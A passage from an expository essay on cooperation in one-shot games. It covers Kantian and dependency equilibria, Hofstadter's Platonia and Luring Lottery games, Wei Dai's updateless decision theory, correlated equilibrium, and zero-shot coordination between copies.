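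A Kantian player may instead meet someone who contributes 1 unit whatever she does. If she scales whole contributions, she contributes about 1.62 units and gets 1.31, while her partner gets 2.12. If she scales only the part above 1 unit, her partner's part is zero and stays at zero, so scaling changes only her own contribution. She then contributes 1 unit too, and both get 1.5. Two Kantian players can still get 2 each, but Sloev and Lianos have to assume that they select the better of the two common contributions that pass the test.

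Their result protects Kantian players from exploitation without changing the best common strategy. But it shows that the multiplicative test depends on an arbitrary choice. If the players in the high-temptation game scale their probabilities of defecting instead of cooperating, joint cooperation passes trivially, although a common probability of 2/3 would give both players more. Simple Kantian equilibrium doesn't have this problem, because it compares all common strategies directly.

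### More than two players

In some larger games, no action counts as cooperation. Hofstadter imagined an oil trillionaire, S. N. Platonia, offering twenty people a billion dollars. Anyone may claim it by telegram, but he pays only if exactly one person does. The players can't communicate or share the prize. Nobody gets anything if they all claim it or if none of them do.

If each player claims the prize with probability p, the chance of exactly one claim is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. Its derivative is 20(1 − p)¹⁸(1 − 20p), so the chance is highest at p = 1/20. Each player should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and claim the prize only if it lands on one chosen face. Exactly one player then claims the prize about 38 per cent of the time, nobody does 36 per cent of the time, and at least two do the other 26 per cent. Each player has a 1.9 per cent chance of winning, worth about $19 million on average.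 With more players, the best probability is still one divided by their number, and the chance of success falls towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

Hofstadter tested a related idea on the readers of *Scientific American*. In his Luring Lottery, anyone could send a postcard asking for any number of entries, and the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that 10,000 readers would think about it seriously. With that many players, the best plan is for each to enter once with a probability of about 1 in 6,667. The expected prize is then nearly $520,000, or about $52 for each reader, even though there is a 22 per cent chance that nobody enters. If all 10,000 readers send one entry each, the prize is $100, and each reader's expected winnings are one cent.

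Of the more than 2,000 postcards that arrived, 1,133 asked for one entry, and many of their senders congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter disagreed, because the best common plan was for almost everybody to stay out. Their restraint made no difference to the prize, because fourteen readers asked for a googolplex of entries (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), which reduced it to practically nothing.

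The volunteer's dilemma is a less extreme case, in which everyone's cooperating works but wastes effort. Suppose three players each receive 1 if at least one of them volunteers, and that volunteering costs 0.3. If all three volunteer, each gets 0.7. If each volunteers with probability p, the expected payoff is

W(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³ − 0.3p.

This is greatest when 3(1 − p)² = 0.3, which gives p ≈ 0.68 and an expected payoff of about 0.76.

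The game also has a symmetric Nash equilibrium in which the players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if volunteering and abstaining give her the same expected payoff. Volunteering gives 0.7 and abstaining gives 1 − (1 − p)², so p is about 0.45. Her expected payoff in this equilibrium is therefore 0.7, the same as from volunteering for certain.

| Common strategy | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers | Expected payoff |
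|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone volunteers | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 0.45 | 16% | 0.70 |
| Best common probability | 0.68 | 3% | 0.76 |

The equilibrium players volunteer too rarely because each weighs the cost against only her own benefit and ignores the benefit to the other two. But they shouldn't all volunteer with certainty either. When everyone else is sure to volunteer, one more volunteer adds a cost and no benefit, so lowering p slightly below 1 always reduces the expected cost by more than the expected benefit. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation by everyone is therefore never the best common strategy in this game, however small the cost.

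### Efficiency and the division of labour

The best common strategy is by definition the best that players can do if they must all use the same one, but they might do better by using different ones. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Roemer proved that the best common strategy of a two-player symmetric game is Pareto efficient if the game is strictly monotone. This condition applies to games in which each player chooses a number, such as an amount of effort or a probability of cooperating. It requires that a higher number from one player either always helps the other or always harms them. Roemer's *How we cooperate* states the theorem for any number of players.

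To prove this, suppose that effort always helps the others, and that some outcome with unequal efforts is at least as good for everyone as the best common strategy. Take a player who makes the greatest effort, and raise everyone else's effort to match hers. This makes her strictly better off, because the others do more while she does the same as before. Everyone now makes the same effort, so this is a common strategy better than the best one, which is impossible. If effort harms the others, as when people fish in a crowded lake, take a player who makes the least effort and lower everyone else's to match.

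Roemer also has a version for concave payoffs, where two players with unequal efforts can both switch to the average of the two without lowering their average payoff. If some outcome were better than the best common strategy for one player and no worse for the other, switching to the average effort would give a better common strategy, which again is impossible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better when the other is more likely to cooperate, so the monotonicity theorem applies. In the high-temptation game, no other pair of independent probabilities gives one player more than 7/3 without giving the other less than 7/3. But the theorem covers only independent choices. Each player could expect 3 if a public signal picked one of them at random to cooperate and the other to defect. In the volunteer's dilemma, each of the three players could expect 0.9 if they picked one volunteer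 by lot.

Where the theorem does not apply, players who use the best common strategy can both do worse than they could by independently following different strategies. Roemer's example is a symmetric version of the Battle of the Sexes, in which each person either insists on a favourite event or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, the one who insists gets 1 and the other gets 0.75. If both insist, they get 0.01 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. The game isn't monotone, because each person does better when the other makes the opposite choice. The best common strategy is to insist about half the time, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.44. Roemer observed that both would do better if one always gave way and the other insisted 60 per cent of the time, for expected payoffs of 0.45 and 0.60 respectively. If the second person always insisted, these would rise to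 0.75 and 1.

The economists Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, turned this weakness into a general criticism. In their example, two players choose circle or square. They get 10 each if both choose circle, 6 each if both choose square, and 100 each if they choose differently. The game could represent a couple who eat well only if one hunts and the other gathers. Without randomising, the simple Kantian equilibrium is for both to choose circle and get 10. If they can randomise, the best common probability of choosing circle is about 0.51, which raises each player's expected payoff to about 54, slightly more than half of the 100 each would get if they chose differently.

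Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre conclude that Roemer's theory works when each player's effort always benefits or always harms the others (monotonicity), but not when efficiency requires people to specialise. In the published article (2019), they describe the difficult cases as those that require "coordinating dissimilar tasks". Their criticism is sound, but dividing the work can also help in monotone games. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, only one volunteer is needed, even though volunteering never harms anyone else. Monotonicity guarantees that players who choose independently cannot all do better than they would under the best common strategy, but assigning roles can still bring large gains.

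Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also argue that Kant's principle is about maxims, not actions, so the players might share the maxim "do the opposite of what your opponent does". That maxim would describe the efficient outcomes of their game, but, like "do whatever the other player does", it isn't a decision procedure when the players move simultaneously. They recognise that the players may need some explicit means of coordinating, and note that much real cooperation relies on agreements, pacts or norms, which have no explicit place in either Roemer's theory or Nash's.

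### Defecting after the roll

Suppose each player in the high-temptation game privately rolls an ordinary die, and the common rule is to cooperate on a 1 to 4 and defect on a 5 or 6. A player who rolls a 5 and defects has followed the rule, even if her partner rolls a 2, cooperates and gets nothing. The procedure is symmetric because both players had the same chances before they rolled.

A player who rolls a 2 and defects is harder to classify. Hofstadter discussed the corresponding case in the Platonia dilemma, where a player with a losing roll might think she has nothing to lose by claiming the prize anyway. He answered that someone who ignores the die never really decided to follow it: "Your decision is revealed by your actions, not by your words before acting." For players who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button that would roll the die and act on the result immediately.

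On this view, the procedure covers both the roll and the action, so a player who overrides her roll has departed from it. Alternatively, the players share a way of reasoning, which they apply again once they know their own rolls. In that case, the shared procedure is not "cooperate with probability 2/3". A player who overrides her roll is still following the shared procedure, and everyone else who gets the same roll will override it too.

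Whether players still follow the die after reconsidering depends on their decision theory. Suppose a player in the high-temptation game has rolled a 2 and believes her partner will follow the rule. She expects 4/3 from cooperating and 13/3 from defecting, so if she is a causal decision theorist, she defects. Her partner reasons the same way and also defects, so they get 1 each.

An evidential decision theorist playing against an exact copy reaches a different answer. If she rolls 1 to 4 and defects, she should expect her copy to defect on those rolls too. Since the copy also defects on a 5 or 6, it always defects, and she gets 1. If she cooperates, the copy cooperates whenever it rolls 1 to 4, and she expects 4/3, so she cooperates. If she rolls a 5 or 6, she expects 13/3 from defecting. Cooperating would be evidence that her copy cooperates on every roll, which would give her only 2. She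 therefore has reason to follow the die whatever she rolls.

The same reasoning fails in the Platonia dilemma. If a player claims the prize after a losing roll, she should expect all the other losers to claim it too, and nobody will be paid. If she holds back, she gets nothing either, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. If she thinks the other nineteen will follow their dice, claiming gives her a 38 per cent chance of a billion dollars. She has a reason to hold back only when she evaluates the whole policy before rolling, because a policy of following the die gives her a 1.9 per cent chance of winning and a policy of always claiming gives her none. Hofstadter's reply explains why a player who claims anyway hasn't followed the policy, but not why she should still follow it once she knows she has lost.

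The other players also can't easily tell whether someone has followed the roll of a private die. In the high-temptation game, an honest player defects a third of the time, so a single defection is weak evidence of cheating. Conversely, taking the right action doesn't prove that a player used the right procedure. Some of Hofstadter's readers wrote to say that they had rolled dice for the Luring Lottery and lost, while others withdrew without rolling. He called this second group well-meaning but a bit lazy. Roemer does not offer Kantian reasoning as an alternative to Nash's in games that people truly play only once, because he thinks it requires trust, which players build through experience or a common culture. A rule with a private die requires more of that trust than a rule of certain cooperation, under which a single defection would expose a cheat.

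## When one procedure gives players different actions

Players who share a decision procedure can still act differently if any of their inputs differ. For example, two players who roll private dice can follow the same rule but act on different rolls. The inputs needn't be random. In the referee's game, both players submitted the plan "cooperate if first, defect if second" and then acted differently because they had different places in the order of moves. A player number, a name or a private message could have the same effect.

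The input can be unrelated to the payoffs. Two animals may be equally strong and want a territory equally, but one arrived first. If every animal fights when it is the owner and gives way when it is the intruder, they all follow the same rule, and no contest ends in a fight. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry.

Players who share a procedure can act differently if they receive different inputs, but they don't have to. In the referee's game, choosing different actions in the two positions gives each player 1.5 on average, while cooperating in either position gives 2. Players who compared these plans before the draw would choose to ignore their positions. In other games players should use their different inputs, and it is surprisingly hard to say how a player who already has her input should decide how to act on it.

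### Wei Dai's example

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, found in 2010 that it seemed to fail in a simple game. Someone makes an exact copy of you and gives one of you the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each of you sees only your own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. You each get $10 if your choices differ and nothing if they match.

Many people would quickly think of pairing 1 with A and 2 with B, and expect their copy to think of it too. Dai wanted to know whether an agent could reach that answer just by reasoning about how her choice is connected to her copy's.

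Under his theory, as the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an agent evaluates her options using the beliefs she had before she observed anything. Causal and evidential decision theorists use the beliefs she has now. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of the first version, UDT1. An agent who receives input X considers each possible output Y and calculates

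EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E).

Here E is a complete history of what happens, and U(E) is its value to the agent. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history supposing her procedure returns Y on input X. McAllister calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition", and the formalism does not specify how she arrives at it. The agent returns the output Y with the highest total.

In Dai's game, the copy with the number 1 has to judge what the procedure would return on input 2 if it returned A on input 1, and what it would return if it returned B. If she thinks the two outputs would be the same, she expects nothing from either choice. If she thinks they would be opposite, she expects $10 from either choice and might as well take A, the first in the alphabet. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing. Treating the outputs as unrelated doesn't help either.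 If she gives the other copy an even chance of choosing A or B, each choice is worth $5 to her, and both copies again break the tie in favour of A.

### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's solution, UDT1.1, has the agent put her input aside at first. She evaluates every function f from inputs to outputs, using

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

picks the best one, and only then looks up her own number in it. There are four such functions in Dai's game.

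| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies still tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies choose from the same list of complete policies. If both take the first of the two best, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. The agent has to ignore her number when choosing a policy, even if she learnt it before she heard the rules, because her input includes everything she remembers.

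UDT1 can also choose badly when there is a single best policy. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers her $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose she believes the simulated agent chooses $10 with probability r, whatever she herself chooses. Taking $10 is then worth 10r and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so she takes $10 if r is above 2/3. An agent who holds that belief however the coin lands always takes $10. An agent who compares whole policies always takes $20, since that policy pays more than any other.

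Dai proposed UDT1.1 for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. Agents with different source code may break ties differently. Suppose their labels are ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. One agent may rank the suits as in bridge and treat spades as "1", while the other may sort the names alphabetically and treat clubs as "1". If each then applies the best policy, they give the same answer and get nothing. Dai concluded from his example that if reasoning about the connection between choices isn't always enough for copies who want the same thing, it is unlikely to produce a good and fair outcome for agents who want different things.

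### Whether UDT1 already had a solution

One defence of UDT1 is that its formula allows an agent to treat the two inputs differently. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will answer B whatever she herself does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will answer A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse. Both turn out to be right, and both get $10. Dai assumed that the two copies' beliefs must mirror each other, but they need not, because 1 and 2 are different inputs.

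The objection to this defence is that the beliefs are chosen to fit the answer. The mathematical intuition is meant to be a general method for working out what follows from a given output, and nothing in the game implies that the procedure returns B on input 2. To be certain that it does, the method must have relied on something outside the game.

The defender can narrow the choice by requiring that, in every game, the agent is certain of her predictions and they are accurate. In Dai's game, only winning sets of beliefs pass this test. But there are two such sets, which mirror each other, so whoever builds the agent has to choose between them, and therefore choose her policy, by alphabetical order or some other arbitrary rule. The defence shows that some UDT1 agents win Dai's game, but it relies on the builder to compare policies, whereas UDT1.1 makes that comparison part of the procedure.

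### The matching and mismatching games

Copies without numbers have nothing to distinguish them. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online post, compares two games for such copies. In the matching game, each player chooses heads or tails, and both get 1 if they choose the same and nothing if they don't. You can be sure of winning with an exact copy of yourself, because if you choose heads for some silly reason, such as alphabetical order, your copy does the same.

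In Tohmé and Viglizzo's mismatching game, each player gets 1 if one chooses heads and the other chooses tails. Any reason you have for choosing heads also leads your copy to choose heads, so you both lose. Tossing a coin is the best you can do, but it wins half the time only if your copy's coin is independent of yours. If your copy is so exact that the coins always land alike, you never win.

Yet the games differ only in what one player's options are called. Swapping the names of the second player's heads and tails turns the matching game into the mismatching game. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make the same switch in a game with two levers, where the players get 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 for pulling different ones. Renaming options makes no difference in ordinary game theory, so both penny games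 have two Nash equilibria in which the players always win and one in which each tosses a fair coin and they win half the time. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten required that the solutions of their theory of equilibrium selection not depend on names. Hofstadter's argument violates that requirement, because its best uniform outcome is worth 1 in the matching game and at most 1/2 in the mismatching game.

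This doesn't undermine the argument in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs distinguish the two options. A player whose form had the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped could still find the option that leaves the other player better off. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game that falls between the two cases. Two players each choose one of ten levers and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers pays 1, and matching on the tenth pays 0.9. Players with no common names for the levers can't agree on one of the nine, and would match only one time in nine if they picked among them at random. They should choose the tenth, which the payoffs single out. Exact copies also share names for the levers, so they can choose the same one of the nine and get 1.

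One commenter on the post objected that the two penny games are equivalent only if names don't matter. The commenter argued that whether two structures count as the same depends on which features one wants to preserve, and that names affect what happens against an exact copy. The reply was that this describes the result without explaining it. If the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots, one could equally say that games played under different sunspots were different games. The reply seems only partly fair to me, since names, unlike sunspots, are inputs to a copy's procedure.

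Another commenter suggested letting the players see their numbers. Player 1 could then choose heads and player 2 tails, as in Dai's game. This would also affect Hofstadter's argument, because copies that can see their numbers needn't act alike in a prisoner's dilemma either. Identical inputs guarantee that the players' actions match, even in games where they would do better to mismatch.

### Agreement and symmetry breaking

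A third commenter compared the games to two standard problems in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and work together. In an agreement problem, all the programs must settle on the same value. In a symmetry-breaking problem, they must take different roles, for example by electing a leader. Researchers in that field usually assume that every machine runs the same program, and they don't expect a method for one problem to solve the other. On this view, it is unsurprising that copies can choose the same action but not different ones.

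Communication often helps programs break symmetry, but it doesn't help exact copies that don't randomise, because each can predict that it will receive the same message it sends. They need some other difference, such as their positions. If three machines stand in a line, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each. Copies can also use chance. Suppose each of two copies tosses a coin n times and sends the other the results as an n-digit binary number. The copy with the smaller number chooses heads and the other chooses tails. If the numbers are equal, each tosses once more and chooses whatever comes up.

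The numbers are equal with probability 1/2ⁿ, which the commenter gave as an upper limit on the chance of failure. The actual chance is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, because when the numbers are equal, the copies still succeed half the time on the last toss. With ten tosses each, they fail once in 2,048 games on average. The protocol needs both independent coins and a channel for exchanging the results. The copies fail half the time if they have only the coins, and always if they have only the channel.

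Players can also use what happened earlier in a game. Treutlein and colleagues have their players pull one of the two levers twice, with each seeing the other's first choice before the second. The players have no common names for the levers, so they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choices or both switching. Two players with the same plan expect a total of 1/2, but if one plans to repeat and the other to switch, they expect −1/2.

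Treutlein and colleagues used this game to find a flaw in other-play, a method of training AI agents to cooperate with partners they haven't trained with. Other-play discourages agents from relying on arbitrary names, but it rates repeating and switching as equally good, so separately trained agents can end up with incompatible plans. A common tie-breaking rule fixed this in their experiments, but they considered it unsatisfactory because the agents were supposed to do without arbitrary conventions agreed in advance. UDT1.1 also depends on a common tie-breaking rule, which copies share only because they are copies.

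The more recent *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives agents a signal to coordinate on, based on what they are both attending to, instead of relying only on suppressing arbitrary conventions.

### A coin that picks the cooperator

Signals can also help in the high-temptation game, where players who use the same strategy and randomise independently can expect at most 7/3 each. If a fair public coin decides which player cooperates and which defects, each has an even chance of getting 0 or 6, and so expects 3. No symmetric arrangement can beat this, because the two players never earn more than 6 between them.

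For exact copies to act differently, the coin has to give them different inputs. If both see only that it landed heads, they do the same thing, so such a coin could help them match but not differ. A traffic light works because drivers on one road see red while drivers on the other see green. Here, each player's input is whether the coin picked her, and the players can share any of four deterministic policies.

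| If picked | If not picked | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 |

Two policies tie for best, as in Dai's game, and the players need to break the tie in the same way. But in this game, the player whom the coin picks to cooperate then has a reason to abandon the policy, because that player gets 0 and would get 1 by defecting.

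Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium makes this precise. *On the Value of Correlation* (2012) calls any probability distribution μ over combinations of actions a correlated strategy. One can imagine a device that draws a combination and tells each player her own part in it. The correlated strategy is a correlated equilibrium if no player who learns her part can expect to gain by doing something else while the others do theirs. For the first of two players, this means that

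Σ_y μ(x, y)[u₁(x, y) − u₁(x′, y)] ≥ 0

for every action x that the device might recommend and every alternative x′, where y is the other player's action. The same must hold for the second player. With the coin, μ gives probability 1/2 to each of the two outcomes with a lone cooperator. When the recommendation is to cooperate and the alternative is to defect, the sum is 1/2 × (0 − 1) = −1/2, so the condition fails.

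The same coin works in the version of chicken where a driver who goes straight alone gets 4. The coin picks one driver to swerve, who gets 1 and would get 0 by going straight. The other driver gets 4 and would get 2 by swerving, so neither gains by departing from the policy. Each driver expects 2.5, compared with about 2.08 if both swerve independently with the best common probability.

Private messages can give players a higher expected payoff than a public coin. Suppose that in chicken each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does, and that if only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator has both drivers swerve half the time and each swerve alone a quarter of the time, but tells each driver only her own move. A driver told to swerve knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was too. She expects 14/3 whether she swerves or goes straight, so she has no reason to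 disobey. Each driver expects 5.25 overall, compared with 4.5 from a public coin that picks one of them to swerve.

No public or private device can achieve anything similar in the prisoner's dilemma. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) shows that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets three requirements, including never recommending a strictly dominated action. Cooperating is strictly dominated, so joint defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

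### Keeping to the policy

The coin arrangement also fails when each player must decide whether to follow it before the coin lands. The weaker concept that game theorists use for this case, coarse correlated equilibrium, requires that no player can gain by opting out at that point and sticking to one action. If the other player follows the coin, a player who always defects gets 1 when the coin picks her to cooperate and 6 when it doesn't, for an average of 3.5 instead of 3. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022), which deals with games among very large populations, proves the general result that a game with a strictly dominant strategy has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which everyone plays that strategy.

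The choice between following the coin and always defecting is in fact another prisoner's dilemma. The row player's expected payoff comes first.

| | Follow the coin | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the coin** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| **Always defect** | 3.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

So early commitment doesn't remove the need for the premise that causal decision theorists reject. Instead of holding the other's policy fixed, each player has to compare the payoff of 3 when both follow the coin with the payoff of 1 when both defect. Dai's game is easier in this respect because once the copies have chosen a winning policy, a copy who departs from it alone loses $10. Even a causal decision theorist who expected the other copy to follow the policy would therefore follow it too.

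Once the coin has landed, evidential reasoning may no longer support the policy either. A player who acts on a private die roll doesn't know what her copy rolled, so her choice on a low roll is evidence about what her copy does on a low roll. A player picked by the coin knows that her copy wasn't picked, so her choice is evidence about what her copy would have done if picked. If she expects her copy to defect when not picked, as the policy requires, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

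An agent who follows UDT1.1 cooperates anyway. She chose her policy using her beliefs from before the toss, and the result of the toss only determines which part of the policy she carries out. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving as if she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make. In its example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat would be worse for her than letting a small theft go, but if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, she does better on average by being someone who carries out hers.

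Whether the player whom the coin picks wants to follow the policy depends on what she values. In McAllister's formalism, U assigns a value to a whole history, regardless of which copy is evaluating it. If U is the sum of the two payoffs, she has no reason to break the policy, because cooperating makes the total 6 and defecting makes it 2. If she cares only about her own payoff, she favours the policy before the toss but would rather break it afterwards. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this kind of instability among the theory's open problems, stating that "indexical" values, which refer to the agent herself, are not reflectively consistent. Dai's original game avoids the problem because its two copies always receive the same amount.

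## Players who are similar but not identical

Exact copies are rare outside thought experiments. Two siblings, or two of Hofstadter's friends, may think alike and still choose differently. An evidential decision theorist will still cooperate if her own choice is strong enough evidence of the other player's.

### How much similarity is enough

Suppose a player thinks the other will match her action with probability q, whichever action she takes. Cooperating is then worth qR + (1 − q)S, and defecting is worth qP + (1 − q)T. She should cooperate if

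q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

T is above R and S is below P, so T − S is always greater than R − P and the threshold is above 1/2. It is 3/4 in the standard game, as in Lewis's analysis, and 6/7 in the high-temptation game. A player who puts q at 0.8 should cooperate in the first and defect in the second.

With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 5/7. In the twenty-player game, a player should cooperate only if she expects at least 13.6 of the other nineteen, on average, to match her. When the game was played, thirteen others matched each defector and five matched each cooperator.

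Similarity may also make one of her choices better evidence of the other player's choice than the other. In the standard game, q_C and q_D (his chances of cooperating if she cooperates and if she defects) count equally. In the high-temptation game, she should cooperate if 2q_C > 1 + 5q_D, so q_D counts two and a half times as much as q_C. Even if she is certain that he will cooperate if she does, she should defect if q_D is more than 1/5.

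Two players can both pass the threshold and still act differently. Suppose they reason identically, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of slipping and doing the opposite of what she concludes. Before a player has worked out the answer, she considers both conclusions equally likely, so her action is good evidence of the conclusion their shared reasoning leads to. The other player's action matches hers unless exactly one of them slips, so q is 0.905. This is above both thresholds, and both players conclude that they should cooperate. In 9.5 per cent of games, exactly one of them slips and defects. In the standard game, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If slips are more frequent, players who still pass the threshold can act differently in up to a quarter of standard games and a seventh of high-temptation games.

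Once the evidential decision theorist has worked out that the shared reasoning leads to cooperation, she knows that the other player will cooperate unless he slips, and her own action gives her no evidence about whether he will slip. In the standard game, cooperating is now worth 1.9 to her and defecting 2.9, so she prefers to defect. Her estimate of 0.905 was reasonable only while she was undecided. For her to still cooperate when she has finished reasoning, cooperating must also be the better choice given her final beliefs.

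### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a solution concept with this property, called dependency equilibrium. He introduced it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played once. He gave a shorter account in *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007), published in *Philosophy of Science*, and recalled there that he had thought of the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

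Let p be a joint probability distribution over the outcomes of a two-player game, which both players believe. It may make their actions depend on each other in any way. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the second player plays y given that the first plays x. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every action x that the first player takes with positive probability and every alternative x′,

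Σ_y p(y | x) u₁(x, y) ≥ Σ_y p(y | x′) u₁(x′, y),

and the same holds for the second player. In words, every action that a player might take has the highest conditional expected payoff. If she might take either of two actions, both must be equally good.

In a correlated equilibrium, the right-hand side has p(y | x) instead of p(y | x′). A player who considers disobeying the mediator assumes that the other player will do what he would have done anyway. In a dependency equilibrium, she revises her expectations of him to fit the action she is considering. If the players act independently, p(y | x) and p(y | x′) are the same, and both conditions reduce to Nash's. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore both a correlated equilibrium and a dependency equilibrium. (Zero-probability actions need some care, and Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, supplied a proof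 for games with two players and two actions each.)

Here is a dependency equilibrium of the standard game.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 0.624 | 0.1 |
| **Row player defects** | 0.1 | 0.176 |

The row player cooperates with probability 0.724. When she does, the column player cooperates with probability 0.624/0.724 ≈ 0.862, so her expected payoff is 2 × 0.862 ≈ 1.72. When she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.1/0.276 ≈ 0.362, so her expected payoff is 3 × 0.362 + 1 × 0.638 ≈ 1.72. The column player's figures are the same, so neither player has a reason to prefer one action to the other. Yet in one game out of five, one of them cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 3. So partial cooperation can happen even when both players follow the equilibrium.

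The difference between 0.862 and 0.362 is exactly 1/2, the point at which an evidential decision theorist becomes indifferent in this game. This indifference also removes the difficulty about finishing one's reasoning, because a player who has done all the calculations still doesn't know which action she will take, so her action can still be news to her. But whatever finally decides her action must also tend to lead the other player to the same action.

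The dependence between the players' choices is essential. If they cooperated independently with probability 0.724, each would still average 1.72, but cooperating would be worth 1.45 and defecting 2.45. The table isn't a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator told a player to cooperate, she would expect 1.72 from obeying and 2.72 from defecting, because she would take the other player's instructions as fixed.

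### Actions that nobody takes

When both players are certain to cooperate, p(y | defect) is again undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability and converge to the equilibrium. For joint cooperation, suppose that the players defect together with a small probability ε, and that each defects alone with probability ε². As ε shrinks, a player who defects becomes almost certain to meet another defector. In the limit, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

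The choice of sequence matters because, if the rare defections were independent, a defector would almost always meet a cooperator and get 3. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so it leaves open what a player believes about an action she is sure not to take. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium provided that both players put q_D at 1/2 or less in the standard game, or at 1/5 or less in the high-temptation game.

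Kidambi and colleagues correctly state that joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, but their proof contains an error. In the sequence they use, the second player defects alone far more often than both players defect together, so he would expect T from defecting, not P as they claim. The sequence above repairs the proof. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, proposed other ways of handling actions with zero probability, although under the stricter definition that Kidambi and colleagues discuss, some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

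### The equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma

Spohn found two families of dependency equilibria in the standard game. In the first, the players are in the same position, and each cooperates with probability x. Both cooperate with probability x(1 + x)/2, each cooperates alone with probability x(1 − x)/2, and both defect with probability (1 − x)(2 − x)/2. Each action has an expected payoff of 1 + x. Joint defection is the case x = 0, joint cooperation is x = 1, and the table above has x ≈ 0.724. The probability that exactly one player cooperates is highest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4 and each player expects 1.5. At that point, whichever action a player takes, the other player matches it with probability 3/4, which is the evidential threshold.

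In the second family, one player does better than the other. In the most unequal case, both cooperate a third of the time, both defect a third of the time, and the same player cooperates alone in the remaining third. That player's expected payoff is 1, and the other's is 2. Each is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the worse-off player can't raise her payoff by changing her action.

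The inequality can't go further, because no dependency equilibrium gives a player less than her security level. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, prove this for any number of players. If a player expected less, she would do better by switching to the action with the best worst case, whatever she believed about the others. So no dependency equilibrium of the standard game makes it certain that a particular player will cooperate alone. A player can still get 0 in a single game, because the proof is about expected payoffs.

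They also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Spohn had shown this for outcomes at least as good as a Nash equilibrium in two-player games. Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium and joint cooperation is better for both players, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. In the version of chicken where a mediator's private messages gave each driver 5.25, it follows that both drivers swerving is a dependency equilibrium, worth 6 to each.

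Spohn favours joint cooperation because it is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium of the standard game. The same is true in every prisoner's dilemma. A player who sometimes cooperates can expect at most R, because cooperating gives her R or the lower payoff S, and if she also sometimes defects, defecting must have the same expected payoff. If she never cooperates, the other player gets S by cooperating and P by defecting, so he defects too, and both get P, which is less than R.

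As a result, joint cooperation is also the best dependency equilibrium of the high-temptation game, even though players with a common strategy could expect 7/3 each by following the rule of cooperating with probability 2/3. That rule isn't a dependency equilibrium, because a player who follows it expects more when she defects than when she cooperates. Exact copies with private dice had reason to follow it only because each treated her action on a given range of rolls as evidence of what her copy would do on those same rolls. In Spohn's definition, a player's evidence is only her action, not the roll that led to it.

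### Choosing among the equilibria

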